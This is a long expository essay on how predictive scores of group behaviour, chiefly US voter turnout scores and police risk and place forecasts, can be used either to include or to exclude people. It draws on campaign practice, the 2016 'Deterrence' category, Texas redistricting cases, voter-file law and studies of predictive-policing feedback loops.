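# Releasing and governing predictive models of group behaviour

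## How one prediction can serve opposite ends

A predictive model of group behaviour estimates how likely each person, household or place in a population is to do or experience something, such as voting in the next election, falling behind on a loan or being the victim of a shooting. Political campaigns, police departments, lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies use such models, mostly to decide where to spend limited money and attention. Some are large machine learning systems, but many are simple regressions on a few columns of records.

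A campaign that estimates how likely each person is to vote can use the estimates to choose whom to remind, and an opponent can use the same estimates to choose whom to discourage. Police departments have used risk scores both to offer services and to pick people for arrest, and lenders have used credit scores both to give people their first loans and to steer borrowers into costly ones. People who build, sell or regulate such a model usually have to make decisions about it before they know how it will be used.

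### From records to a score

Voting is a good first case because campaigns and their suppliers publish a fair amount about how they predict it. In the United States, state election offices keep files of registered voters, which record whether each person voted but not how, since the ballot is secret. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, the standard account of the practice, call this history the most important data for predicting turnout. Campaigns add age, census figures for the neighbourhood and sometimes consumer data, though Nickerson and Rogers think consumer data is overrated because most of it adds nothing once the model includes past behaviour.

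Murmuration, a US organisation that supplies voter data to partner groups, documents the remaining steps for its Presidential General Turnout Score. Its analysts start with whether each person voted in November 2024. For each state, they fit a model to 200,000 people whose outcome they know, using software that searches for the combination of other records that best reproduces those outcomes. They then run the model on the voter file to give each person a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to vote in November 2028. Sorting the file by this score produces a ranked list.

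A score is a model's estimate of a future behaviour for one person, household or place. Some suppliers write the same score as 50 and others as 0.5. Murmuration tested its scores on 50,000 people in each state whom it had held back from training. In the highest-scoring fifth, 93% had voted in 2024. Murmuration puts that at 46% above the average, which implies that about 64% of the whole test group voted. The rate in the lowest fifth works out at roughly 17%. The test shows that the model can sort people it wasn't trained on, but the training outcomes came from the same election, so how well the sorting will hold in 2028 is a guess. Turnout is also easy to predict because people tend to vote, or not vote, as they did before. By contrast, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, found most of 484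 outcomes in the lives of teenagers and their families hard to predict.

That 64% is a base rate, the share of a group that does the thing in question. Scores depend heavily on the base rate. In Murmuration's table for presidential elections, a voter needs a score of 73 to be in the top half. In its table for local elections, where far fewer people vote, a voter needs only 14. A campaign that used a cut-off of 70 in a presidential race and kept it for a school board race would go from contacting more than half of all voters to contacting fewer than a tenth.

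Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes. In *New Municipal Turnout Score in VAN*, a notice about a 2021 score, the Michigan Democratic Party's data team told local campaigns to expect half of all voters with a score of 50 to vote. When scores are calibrated, an analyst can add them up as probabilities to get the expected number of votes, and their average equals the base rate.

Calibration describes groups, not individuals. Nickerson and Rogers note that a candidate-support score of 50 does not mean a person is undecided, because the person may have strong opinions that don't show up in the records. Turnout scores have the same limit. A group of people scored at 0.5 could consist entirely of people who are unsure whether they will vote, or half of people who always vote and half of people who never do.

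Many commercial scores are not calibrated. DSPolitical, a firm that sells access to a 2026 Democratic primary turnout model built by the data company Catalist, warns customers that a score of 80 is a relative rank, not an 80% chance of voting. The California Republican Party's *Modeled Scores*, a page on the scores that the Republican National Committee's data operation gives every registered voter in the state, similarly cautions against reading them as predictions about any one person. Such a ranking is no use for forecasting a vote total, but it is adequate for picking people from the top, middle or bottom of a list, whether to help or harm them.

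### One list, two action rules

A score affects people only through an action rule, which sets which end of the ranking to pick, where the cut-off lies, and what happens to the people on each side of it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation. An organisation first predicts, then sorts people into categories, usually by a threshold, and then chooses among the actions open to it. One of the paper's examples is the predicted chance that a defendant will fail to appear for trial. A court can respond to a high score by detaining the defendant or by providing supportive services that help them attend.

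Suppose that 1,000 registered voters have calibrated turnout scores: 300 at 0.2, 400 at 0.5 and 300 at 0.9. If no one contacts them, 60 + 200 + 270 = 530 should vote. One organisation sends a reminder to the 400 people in the middle band and raises their turnout by 3 percentage points. Another sends the same 400 people a discouraging message and lowers it by 3 points.

| Score | Voters | Expected votes, no contact | After a reminder to the middle band | After a discouraging message to the middle band |
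|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 212 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 530 | 542 | 518 |

The reminder adds 12 votes and the discouraging message removes 12. Both senders used the same list and chose the same band of it, so a better model would have helped both of them more.

People with an intermediate predicted chance of voting are the natural target for reminders, at least in the United States. Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009), in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, proposed that a campaign can move only people who are nearly indifferent between voting and staying home, and that who those people are depends on general interest in the election. Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?*, reanalysed individual records from 122 experiments and also found the largest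 effects among people of intermediate propensity, but only in the American experiments.

The example uses equal and opposite effects of 3 points to keep the arithmetic simple, but 3 points is a generous figure. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, by Mann and Haenschen, reanalysed 240 US experiments. In even-year general elections, a doorstep visit raised turnout by about 3 points among people whom canvassers actually reached, while ordinary mail raised it by 0.28 points among people who were sent it. At that rate, a postcard to the middle band would add about one vote instead of 12. Evidence on discouragement is weaker. On Wisconsin reported that a team led by Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that people who saw vote-discouraging Facebook ads in 2016 were 1.9 percent less likely to vote. That study compared people who happened to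 see the ads with people who did not, so the ads may not have caused the difference.

Neither figure comes from the score. A turnout or risk score estimates what will happen if nobody steps in, and *Triage Score* (2026) argues that such an estimate provides no information about how the same person would respond to an intervention. Raji and colleagues write the difference as two rules. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome without the intervention, Y(1) the outcome with it, X the person's records and t a cut-off. Then an organisation can act on people for whom

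- E[Y(0) | X] > t, the expected outcome if left alone, which is an ordinary score, or
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t, the expected change that the intervention would bring.

Estimating how much an intervention changes behaviour takes experiments or careful causal work, and the estimate applies only to that intervention. Nickerson and Rogers describe campaigns building "responsiveness scores" this way and say that predicting who will respond is difficult. Most organisations therefore use the ordinary score and rely on their own beliefs about what a reminder, a visit or a warning will do. This is a large part of why the same score is so easy to use for different purposes, since it was built without reference to any of them.

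### Four forms of exclusion

Inclusive use means offering people a service, a vote reminder, credit or protection based on a score. Exclusionary use takes four forms, which leave different amounts of evidence.

An organisation can leave people out of an offer it makes to others. It can refuse them when they ask for something, as a lender does when it rejects a loan application. It can discourage them from doing something they might have done, as the second sender did with the middle band. And it can target people because of their scores, either to exploit them (with a loan designed to fail) or to police them (with repeated stops or a place on an arrest list).

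Skipping people is by far the most ordinary of these uses. Murmuration suggests two uses for its presidential turnout score: sending messages about an issue to people scoring 70 to 100, who will probably vote anyway, and sending reminders to likely supporters scoring 35 to 70. Both rules are sensible, but neither reaches people scoring below 35, who make up between a fifth and three tenths of voters in Murmuration's own national table. DSPolitical says that newly registered voters rarely get a high score from its model because they have too little history, and it advises campaigns that want to reach them to build a separate list. Coefficient, a vendor of modelled voter files, offers "suppression" segments as a standard part of its product. In this trade, suppression means leaving low-value names out of expensive outreach, not keeping people away from the polls.

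Not all of this is wrongdoing. A campaign with money for 400 reminders has to leave out 600 people, and nobody has a right to a candidate's mail. It becomes a problem when every campaign in a district buys similar scores, because they all leave out the same people, even though 60 of the 300 voters scored 0.2 in the example would vote without a reminder. The Michigan Democratic Party's data team preferred to use its score to add people whose voting history would not have qualified them for contact, and recommended against using it to narrow a list.

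Skipping people also leaves almost no trace. A refused applicant knows about the refusal, a discouraging message can be saved and shown to a journalist, and an arrest produces paperwork, but a person who was skipped receives nothing to keep, compare or complain about. The only record is the contact list, which is held by the organisation that made it, and an outsider would also need the full scored file to see who is missing. Even then, measuring how many votes or loans the skipping may have prevented requires a comparison group.

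### Dual use without a weapon

The European Union's definition of "dual use", quoted in *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), covers goods, software and technology with "both civilian and military applications". *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) traces the dual-use dilemma to nuclear and life-science research. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, describe the case of the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who found a way to make the H5N1 bird flu virus pass between ferrets. The Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he could publish, which gave it the chance to block a single dangerous result, and later granted the licence.

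A predictive model is dual-use when the same output, such as a turnout score, can be used to include people or to exclude them. The harm comes from many small decisions about a group, most of them trivial on their own, and the harmful user is often a lawful, paying customer.

Such harm can be hard to detect, as the example of the 1,000 voters shows. Suppose that the scores are exactly right and that people decide independently of one another. The vote total will still vary around 530 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13 votes, so a count of 518 would not be surprising. Among a million voters in the same proportions, the discouraging message reduces the total by 12,000 votes, while the standard deviation is only about 420. Even then, an election official could not detect the effect from the returns unless they knew what turnout would have been without the message.

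Definitions of dual use that rest on intent fit such predictions badly. Kaffee and colleagues, writing about language technology, define dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. They exclude unintended harms and tools whose main use is harmful, giving the prediction of reoffending as an example of the latter. Leins and colleagues take a similar view of a model that predicted prison terms from Chinese court cases, where the primary use was already the worry. A campaign that skips the same poor neighbourhood every two years has no malice, so it would fall outside the definition. Whether predicting reoffending is mainly harmful depends on what the court can do with a high score. Where it can only release or detain people, Kaffee and colleagues are right, and calling the tool "dual use" would make it sound better than it is. Where the court can also pay for transport,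 treatment or a reminder call, the same score has a real inclusive use. The label therefore needs checking against the actions available in each place. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), on the site Impact Ethics, approaches the question from research ethics and finds the civilian-or-military framing far too simple, because the concept is useful for moving attention from intent to responsibility.

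### Who is involved

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because several parties handle the work. The data holder, such as an election office, police department or credit bureau, has the records from which a model learns. The developer fits the model. A downstream user is anyone who receives the model or its scores after release, directly or from another user. Release here includes handing over the model, scores, code or training data. The person scored is the one a score describes. The regulator is any public body that can make rules for the others or penalise them, such as an election authority, a consumer finance agency or a court.

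One organisation can fill several of these roles, or different organisations can fill each one. Catalist builds a model partly from public voter files, DSPolitical sells access to it, and a campaign buys an audience and sends the messages. In Michigan, the data firm TargetSmart built the score and the state party passed it on to local campaigns. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many public agencies also use models built by others because they lack the data or staff to train their own. The model they buy or take from a public source was often developed on a different population, and they cannot rely on the vendor's accuracy figures to judge how well it will work locally.

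The people scored far outnumber the people who decide about them, and they are seldom party to any of the contracts. Liu and colleagues describe them as able only to respond, appeal or contest. They can do so only if they know a decision was made, so a regulator who relies on complaints will hear far more about refusals than about people who were skipped without knowing it.

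## How turnout scores are used to mobilise voters and to discourage them

Even national campaigns predict turnout almost entirely from the record of past voting in the voter file, as Ross and Spencer (2024) note in *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence*. Most states give campaigns the file for free, so a school board candidate has the same main predictor as a presidential candidate.

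States use vote histories to maintain their voter rolls, and did not start collecting them for campaigns. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires states to keep accurate rolls. It also lets them cancel a registration when a person ignores a notice asking them to confirm a change of address and then does not vote through two federal general elections. A state can apply that rule only if it knows who voted. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 then made every state merge its local lists into one computerised list. Around 2004, about 20 states sold or gave vote histories to candidates and parties. Ross and Spencer now count 46 that do so, out of the 49 states that require registration.

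Vote history can be used to exclude people before anyone fits a model to it. The cancellation rule is a simple action rule under which people who don't vote can lose their registration, but only after a written notice and a wait of two elections. A campaign doesn't have to give notice or wait before dropping the same people from its contact list.

### Whom reminders move

Campaigns took up vote histories because experiments had shown that canvassing works. Before the 1998 midterm election, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US labour unions, canvassed one group of voters but not a random control group, and the canvassed group voted at a significantly higher rate. The political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber used the same design and found that face-to-face canvassing raised turnout by nearly 10%, though later estimates, such as Mann and Haenschen's, are much lower. In a 2004 handbook,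 Green and Gerber advised campaigns to pick individuals by voting history and likely party, rather than work through whole neighbourhoods as earlier canvassers had.

Reminders in the United States work best on people with middling turnout scores, so they narrow the participation gap between middle and high scorers but widen the gap between middle and low scorers. Among the 1,000 voters in the earlier example, a reminder raised turnout in the middle band from 50% to 53%, while turnout stayed at 90% in the top band and 20% in the bottom band.

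Which voters score near 50 depends on the election. By Murmuration's cut-offs, a person with a score of 50 is in the less active half of registered voters in a presidential election but among the most regular voters in a local one. A campaign that sends reminders to everyone near 50 will therefore mostly reach occasional voters in a presidential race and habitual voters in a local race. The local campaign probably widens the participation gap, even though its organisers followed the standard advice to target middle scores.

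People with the lowest turnout scores may also be easier to mobilise than they appear. Some experiments have found that canvassing does little for people who rarely or never vote. Ross and Spencer object that these experiments assume methods suited to frequent voters should work on everyone. They cite Lisa García Bedolla and Melissa Michelson, who found that canvassers from marginalised communities were quite effective at turning out infrequent voters and non-voters. If that is right, some apparent indifference is a reaction to who does the canvassing. A turnout score can't show whether this is so, because it estimates what people do when they aren't canvassed. Campaigns seldom pay to find out, since the conventional view is that non-voters cost too much to reach.

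### Campaigns that skip poor voters

Poor Americans vote less than rich ones, so they tend to get lower turnout scores. In the 2020 presidential election, 53% of citizens with family incomes below $30,000 reported voting, compared with 83% of those above $100,000. Someone who misses an election because of a work shift, an illness or a rejected ballot is recorded as a non-voter, gets a lower score and hears from fewer campaigns next time. With less contact, they are less likely to vote, which lowers their score again. Ross and Spencer argue that this cycle affects the poor most because they are more exposed to the mishaps that start it.

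Ross and Spencer compared how often richer and poorer people were contacted, using the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey of about 55,000 people that asked in most election years whether a candidate, party or other organisation had contacted the respondent. Between 2006 and 2016 an average of 65% said yes. The people who heard from nobody were twice as likely to be in the poorest fifth as in the richest. An older survey had put the gap in contact between those two fifths at around 15 percentage points from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, and it was 16 points in 2006. It then rose to 27 points in 2010 and 28 in 2014, before it fell to 20 in 2016. They think the Trump campaign's pursuit of less wealthy, unaffiliated voters explains the 2016 figure.

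The jump coincides with the spread of vote histories. In 16 states that began releasing them in 2010, contact with the poor fell by 7% in the first election after the change and by another 20% by 2014. Contact with the rich did not fall in the same way.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 16 states closely resembled the 20 that had released histories since 2004 or earlier, both before and after the law changed. If campaigns cut back just as much where the law had stayed the same, the new laws probably did not cause the cuts. Only Nebraska and Hawaii released no histories throughout, and two states are too few for a good control group. Ross and Spencer admit that they cannot prove causation and that some other trait of the states may explain both the laws and the contact rates. They consider the direction of causation less important than the strength of the correlation, but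 it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to release the data, because withholding a file that did not cause the gap would do little to close it.

Ross and Spencer still oppose a ban on sharing vote histories, because campaigns already hold old files and would start guessing turnout from income and education as these went out of date. A poor woman who votes in every election stays on the list because of her recorded history, but under these guesses she would score as a likely non-voter and campaigns would drop her too.

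Ross and Spencer would pay campaigns to contact people with lower turnout scores, since courts would probably treat canvassing as speech or association and refuse to let a legislature compel it. Seattle already sends every registered voter four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office, but an evaluation found that participation grew most among white, older and richer residents and regular voters. Ross and Spencer suggest sending vouchers only to inactive or first-time voters. An election office would have to identify those people with the same data that campaigns use to decide whom to skip.

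### The "Deterrence" category

Campaigns that skip people mostly do so to save money, but the name of one 2016 Trump campaign category suggests an aim of discouraging people from voting. *3.5 million Black Americans were profiled and categorised as 'Deterrence'*, an investigation by Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues for Britain's Channel 4 News, described a leaked database that the campaign's digital team had used, with details on almost 200 million Americans. In 16 battleground states, an algorithm had sorted millions of voters into eight audiences for tailored advertising on Facebook and other platforms. One audience was called "Deterrence", and the campaign's chief data scientist later said publicly that it contained people the campaign hoped would not vote.

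The category included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people were 32% of the population and 61% of the category. In Wisconsin, they were 5.4% and 17%. These figures don't show that the algorithm used race as an input, because most Black voters support Democrats and a model that picked out likely Clinton voters who might stay home would select many of them anyway.

It is much less clear what the campaign did with the list. Brad Parscale, its digital director, told the US television programme *Frontline* that he was "nearly 100 percent sure" it had run no campaigns that targeted African Americans. But the Channel 4 team saw a confidential document from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on the campaign and is notorious for acquiring Facebook users' data. According to the document, the campaign spent $55,000 in Georgia alone on a video aimed at Black voters about Hillary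 Clinton's past use of the phrase "super predators". That contradicts Parscale, although attacking an opponent's record is ordinary campaigning.

Facebook had no public library of political ads in 2016, and many of the campaign's ads could disappear from users' feeds once it stopped paying for them. Without the audience lists, Rabkin and colleagues could not establish how the campaign had treated people in the category on Facebook. The label is good evidence of what the campaign wanted but not of what happened, because a campaign might also use such a list to keep its own reminders away from likely opponents. Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years, but Barack Obama was also no longer on the ballot. Jamal Watkins, a vice president of the civil rights organisation NAACP, told Channel 4 that his side uses similar data to encourage people to vote.

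### What discouraging ads did in 2016

Researchers have a record of who saw one set of ads from that election. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, asked a panel of Americans to install software that worked like an ad blocker but recorded ads instead of hiding them. About 13,500 people used it for the six weeks before election day, and 10,441 completed a survey about themselves and their politics. TargetSmart, which later built Michigan's municipal turnout score, helped match the panel to state voter files, so the researchers could tell which panel members had voted, though they received no names.

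Researchers identified 59,771 voter suppression ads on Facebook, all from sponsors that had filed no campaign reports with the federal authorities. Their broad definition covers calls to boycott the election and deceptive messages about voting, but also ads that promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate of the viewer's own side. Ordinary campaigns also run ads of the last two kinds.

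The study's strongest evidence is on targeting, because the software logged each ad as it appeared. Non-white people in battleground states who lived in counties with non-white majorities received significantly more of the ads than others, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and party. Barncard, in the university's article on the study, *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, puts the rate at nearly ten times that of white people in white-majority counties elsewhere.

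The Internet Research Agency, the Russian operation that bought some of the ads, picked its audience from Facebook's own list of interests, using terms such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history". The advertisers did not need a turnout model, and restricting access to every turnout score would not have stopped the agency.

The evidence on turnout is weaker. Kim and colleagues reweighted the people who had not seen the suppression ads to match those who had on 35 characteristics, including past voting. After that, 67.75% of the unexposed group and 65.89% of the exposed group had voted, a difference of 1.86 points, which the researchers call a small effect. People who had seen the suppression ads voted less than people who had seen only other political ads, but that difference was not statistically significant. The exposed group's turnout also did not differ significantly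 from that of people who had seen no political ads, which weakens the claim that the ads kept them at home.

Kim and colleagues argue that exposure to ads is free of self-selection because Facebook users cannot choose which ads they see. Other sources of bias remain, because advertisers choose people for reasons that may also affect whether they vote, and people who spend longer on Facebook see more ads. The researchers ran several checks, including one on the same people's turnout in 2012, before any of these ads appeared, and found little sign of a spurious effect. They still warn that causal inference from observational data has inherent limits.

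The study's estimate of 4.7 million lost votes, which the university's article repeated, is too high even if the ads did reduce turnout. The study arrives at it by equating the average drop of 1.86% with 4.7 million votes, but that is 1.86% of about 253 million people, roughly the whole voting-age population. The estimate would therefore be right only if every adult in the country had seen the ads.

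The 14.2% drop reported for the targeted group comes from comparing non-white people in minority counties of battleground states who saw the ads with white people in white-majority counties of other states who did not. These two groups differ in many ways besides whether they saw the ads. A like-for-like comparison, between non-white people in those same minority counties who did and did not see the ads, gives an even larger difference of 17.3 points. Facebook ads are unlikely to have had so large an effect when a doorstep conversation moves turnout by about 3 points. Most of the 17 points probably reflects differences between the two sets of people that the 35 characteristics missed. Estimates for some of the subgroups are also imprecise.

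### Hispanic districts on paper

People who draw electoral districts can also use a group's low turnout against it, without sending anyone a message. When Texas redrew its districts in 2011, the Voting Rights Act required it to show that the new lines would not reduce minority voters' ability to elect their preferred candidates. Texas based its argument on population figures, such as the Hispanic share of a district's adult citizens. That share includes people who do not vote and so do not affect the result.

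In Congressional District 23, in west Texas, Hispanics were 58.4% of adult citizens but cast a much smaller share of the votes. One expert witness found that other adult citizens voted at nearly twice the Hispanic rate. At exactly twice the rate, Hispanics would cast 0.584 / (0.584 + 2 × 0.416), or about 41%, of the votes. Another expert estimated their share at 40.8% in the 2010 election. The incumbent that year, Ciro Rodriguez, won about 85% of Hispanic votes and 18% of the rest, which comes to 0.408 × 0.847 + 0.592 × 0.181, or 45%, and he lost to the Republican Francisco Canseco. With the same split in preferences, Hispanic voters would have needed to cast about 48% of the votes to elect their candidate.

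A map-drawer can therefore protect Canseco by swapping active Hispanic neighbourhoods for inactive ones without changing the Hispanic share of the population. In November 2010 Eric Opiela, a lawyer for the speaker of the Texas House, proposed something close to this in an email to Gerardo Interiano, who was drawing maps. Opiela wanted a measure that would help give a district a majority-Hispanic population while keeping Hispanic registration and turnout as low as possible, and he thought it would be especially useful for protecting Canseco. Interiano replied that he would gladly help.

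In *State of Texas v. United States of America* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to approve Texas's new district maps. The judges concluded that the map-drawers had consciously replaced many of District 23's active Hispanic voters with low-turnout ones. The map-drawers had moved more than 600,000 people in and out of the district, which was only 149,000 over its required size. The judges reached a similar conclusion about state House District 117 in San Antonio. Experts compared the old and new districts by recalculating past statewide election results within each set of boundaries.

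| | District 23, old lines | District 23, new lines | House District 117, old lines | House District 117, new lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share of adult citizens | 58.4% | 58.5% | about 59% | 63.8% |
| Elections carried by minority-preferred candidates, out of the ten that Texas's expert used | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Elections carried by minority-preferred candidates, out of the five that the federal government's expert used | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

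Both districts became at least slightly more Hispanic on paper, but the candidates Hispanic voters preferred did worse. In District 23, the Hispanic share of votes cast fell from an average of 39% to 36.5%. At 2010 levels of support, that change would take about 1.7 points from the Hispanic-preferred candidate, a large loss in a district with close elections.

Two of the three judges said they did not rely on turnout data in the finding on District 23, but it was central to the finding on House District 117. Interiano testified that a ground rule was to keep Spanish-surnamed voters just above half of those registered. The map-drawers moved two poor Hispanic communities with low turnout, Somerset and Whispering Winds, into the district, although the representative who was losing them had repeatedly asked to keep them. He offered an area with a similar Hispanic population in exchange, and the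 map-drawers refused. By his unchallenged account, the only plausible reason was that people in the area he offered voted more. The judges added that choosing among Hispanic voters by party might be acceptable under that part of the Act, but that choosing by their turnout record was not.

In a separate challenge to the congressional map, *Perez et al v. Perry et al*, a second court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, found by two votes to one that the map-drawer Ryan Downton had created the "facade of a Latino opportunity district". His changes had widened the turnout gap between voters with Spanish surnames and others by 4.1%. Downton denied manipulating turnout, but the majority did not believe him. Texas's mapping software lacked the specific datasets that Opiela had asked for, but the majority said that map-drawers could manipulate turnout with the data it did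 contain, and that the state attorney general's office had produced reports estimating turnout by race for small voting areas. The map-drawers therefore did not need a turnout score for each person.

These findings have had little legal force since. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed advance approval to change their voting rules, and two days later it vacated the 2012 judgment, as the Texas judges recount in *Perez v. Abbott* (2017). The dispute in Washington ended without a new ruling on the facts. In 2018 the Supreme Court reversed most of the Texas court's decision on the replacement maps that the legislature adopted in 2013.

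### Who may hold the voter file

State laws commonly list the permitted uses of voter files. California allows election, scholarly, journalistic, political and governmental uses, which excludes ordinary marketing. But this kind of rule does not distinguish between reminding people to vote, urging them to stay home and leaving poor voters off a contact list, because all three are political uses.

Federal law also limits how far states can restrict the use of voter files. Maine let groups obtain its file to check how well the state maintained its rolls, but barred them from using it for other purposes and from publishing voters' details. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Boston held that the National Voter Registration Act, which opens records about roll maintenance to the public, overrides those bans.

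The legal scholars Chris Elmendorf and Abby Wood have proposed a narrower restriction, a licence that would forbid its holder to merge vote histories with estimates of party support or with commercial data. This would make a "Deterrence" list harder to build, because a campaign has to know both how likely people are to vote and whom they would vote for. It would equally hamper a campaign that wants to remind its own supporters to vote, which needs the same information. Ross and Spencer favour the idea, but they think it would be impossible in practice to police how campaigns use vote histories for canvassing.

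Since May 2025 the biggest dispute over access has been between the states and the federal government. The Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025) follows the department's demands to nearly every state for election records, including full copies of registration lists with driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers. The lists can also include party affiliation and voting history, according to ACLU of DC's *Common Cause v. DOJ* (2026), a page on a lawsuit against the demands. Pamela Bondi, then attorney general, defended the demands in a Justice Department press release on the ground that election integrity requires accurate rolls. Most states have declined to hand over complete lists, as Clinger (2025) notes in *Can the Federal Government Force States to Hand Over Citizens' Voter Information?*

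By 10 November 2026 the department had sued 30 states and Washington, DC, and 28 of those 31 suits had been dismissed. In June 2026 it also lost on appeal in its attempt to get Michigan's unredacted voter file. Harding (2026) reported in *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls* that the case could go to the Supreme Court.

The department wanted the files so that it could check them against federal immigration databases and press states to remove anyone it judged ineligible. Errors in that kind of matching can lead to citizens losing their registration, whereas an error in a campaign's score usually affects only whether someone gets a phone call. In October 2026 a federal judge struck the plan down, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026). Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*,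 written for the voting-rights outlet Democracy Docket, reported that the ruling also bars the programme from using files that some states had already handed over voluntarily.

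## How police risk scores lead to services or to arrests

Police departments score people and places using their own records of arrests and reported crimes. A place forecast ranks small areas by how likely crime is there in the next shift or week, and commanders use it to decide where to send patrols. A person score estimates how likely a named individual is to shoot someone, get shot or be arrested. It can lead to a visit from an officer, tougher prosecution or a job offer.

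Police files are much less complete than voter files because they hold only the crimes that residents report or officers come across. Officers who act on a forecast add to these files, so the forecast can produce some of the evidence that seems to confirm it.

### How patrols change the records

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. The department sends all its patrols to the first district because it has more recorded offences. Officers there record 5 offences a week, and nobody records any in the second district. After ten weeks, the files show 110 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. The first district's share has risen from 60% to 73%, and an analyst who saw only the files would conclude that the department had correctly forecast more crime there.

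The all-or-nothing patrol rule makes this example extreme. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a milder rule, under which a district's chance of a patrol each day equals its share of the records. The paper models the records as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each district. Each day the department draws a ball to choose a district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

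When crime is equal across the districts, each colour's share of the urn settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the larger colour's share averages 60% and falls between about 50% and 70% in 95% of runs. The imbalance doesn't grow on average under this rule, but the department never learns that the districts have equal crime.

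In a model by Ensign and colleagues, a district with even slightly more crime than another eventually receives all the patrols. In their example, an officer has a 10% chance of finding crime on a visit to one district and an 11% chance in the other. A visit to the busier district is slightly more likely to add a record, which makes the next visit there more likely. At those rates the process is extremely slow. The busier district's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the quieter district's records to the busier one's fell by half.

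Patrols converged on one neighbourhood much faster in a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, where the gap between the two neighbourhoods was larger and old records expired. Estimated drug use would have justified sending about 57% of patrols to the busier neighbourhood, but it received all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they enter the data whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols instead of 57%, a small error. But when they ran the algorithm behind PredPol, for years the most widely used commercial forecasting software, it seemed prone to the loop even with many reported incidents in the data. The danger is probably greater for offences that police find by looking, such as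 drug possession, than for those that victims report, such as burglary.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require changing the forecasting software. If officers go to one district on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the offences they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought patrols close to matching the true crime rates. It works only if every district gets some patrols, so it could not help the department in the first example, which has no discoveries from the second district. It also assumes that reports and discoveries reflect the real amount of crime in each place.

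### Tests in Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

PredPol borrowed its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in each box on a map as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the box's usual rate, each tᵢ is the time of a past recorded crime, θ is the number of further crimes that each one is expected to set off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The formula has no term for race. The Markup (2021) reported the company's position that this eliminates the possibility of civil rights violations seen with other models. But every recorded crime raises the forecast for its box, and where officers record crime depends partly on where they already patrol.

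The statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a predictive policing algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records and compared those records with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum described the study as a demonstration of how such software may amplify existing bias.

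Critics replied that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that it relied on crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that she and Isaac had used crime reports too, and that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. She added that any police records will cover some neighbourhoods better than others. This defends the mechanism well, but the Oakland study can't show how large the bias would be in burglary forecasts.

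Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for bias in a field trial. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Each day's map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

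The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the comparison days. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to higher crime in the boxes it chose, since arrests per crime were no higher there and were lower in one division (8.5% against 14.9%).

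Brantingham and colleagues' comparison of patrol maps made by analysts and by an algorithm is the best evidence from real patrols, but it tests only whether the two lead to different results. It would show no difference if both sent officers to the wrong neighbourhoods. The maps also alternated from day to day for only about six to eight months in each division, so the study was unlikely to detect a feedback loop that builds over years. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to predictions based on arrests or on offences that officers have discretion over.

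Victims' reports are also biased, because victims in some districts seldom contact the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues on simulated crime in Bogotá. Forecasts built from reports showed fewer hot spots in those districts, whatever the true crime rate. Residents there would get too little protection rather than too many patrols.

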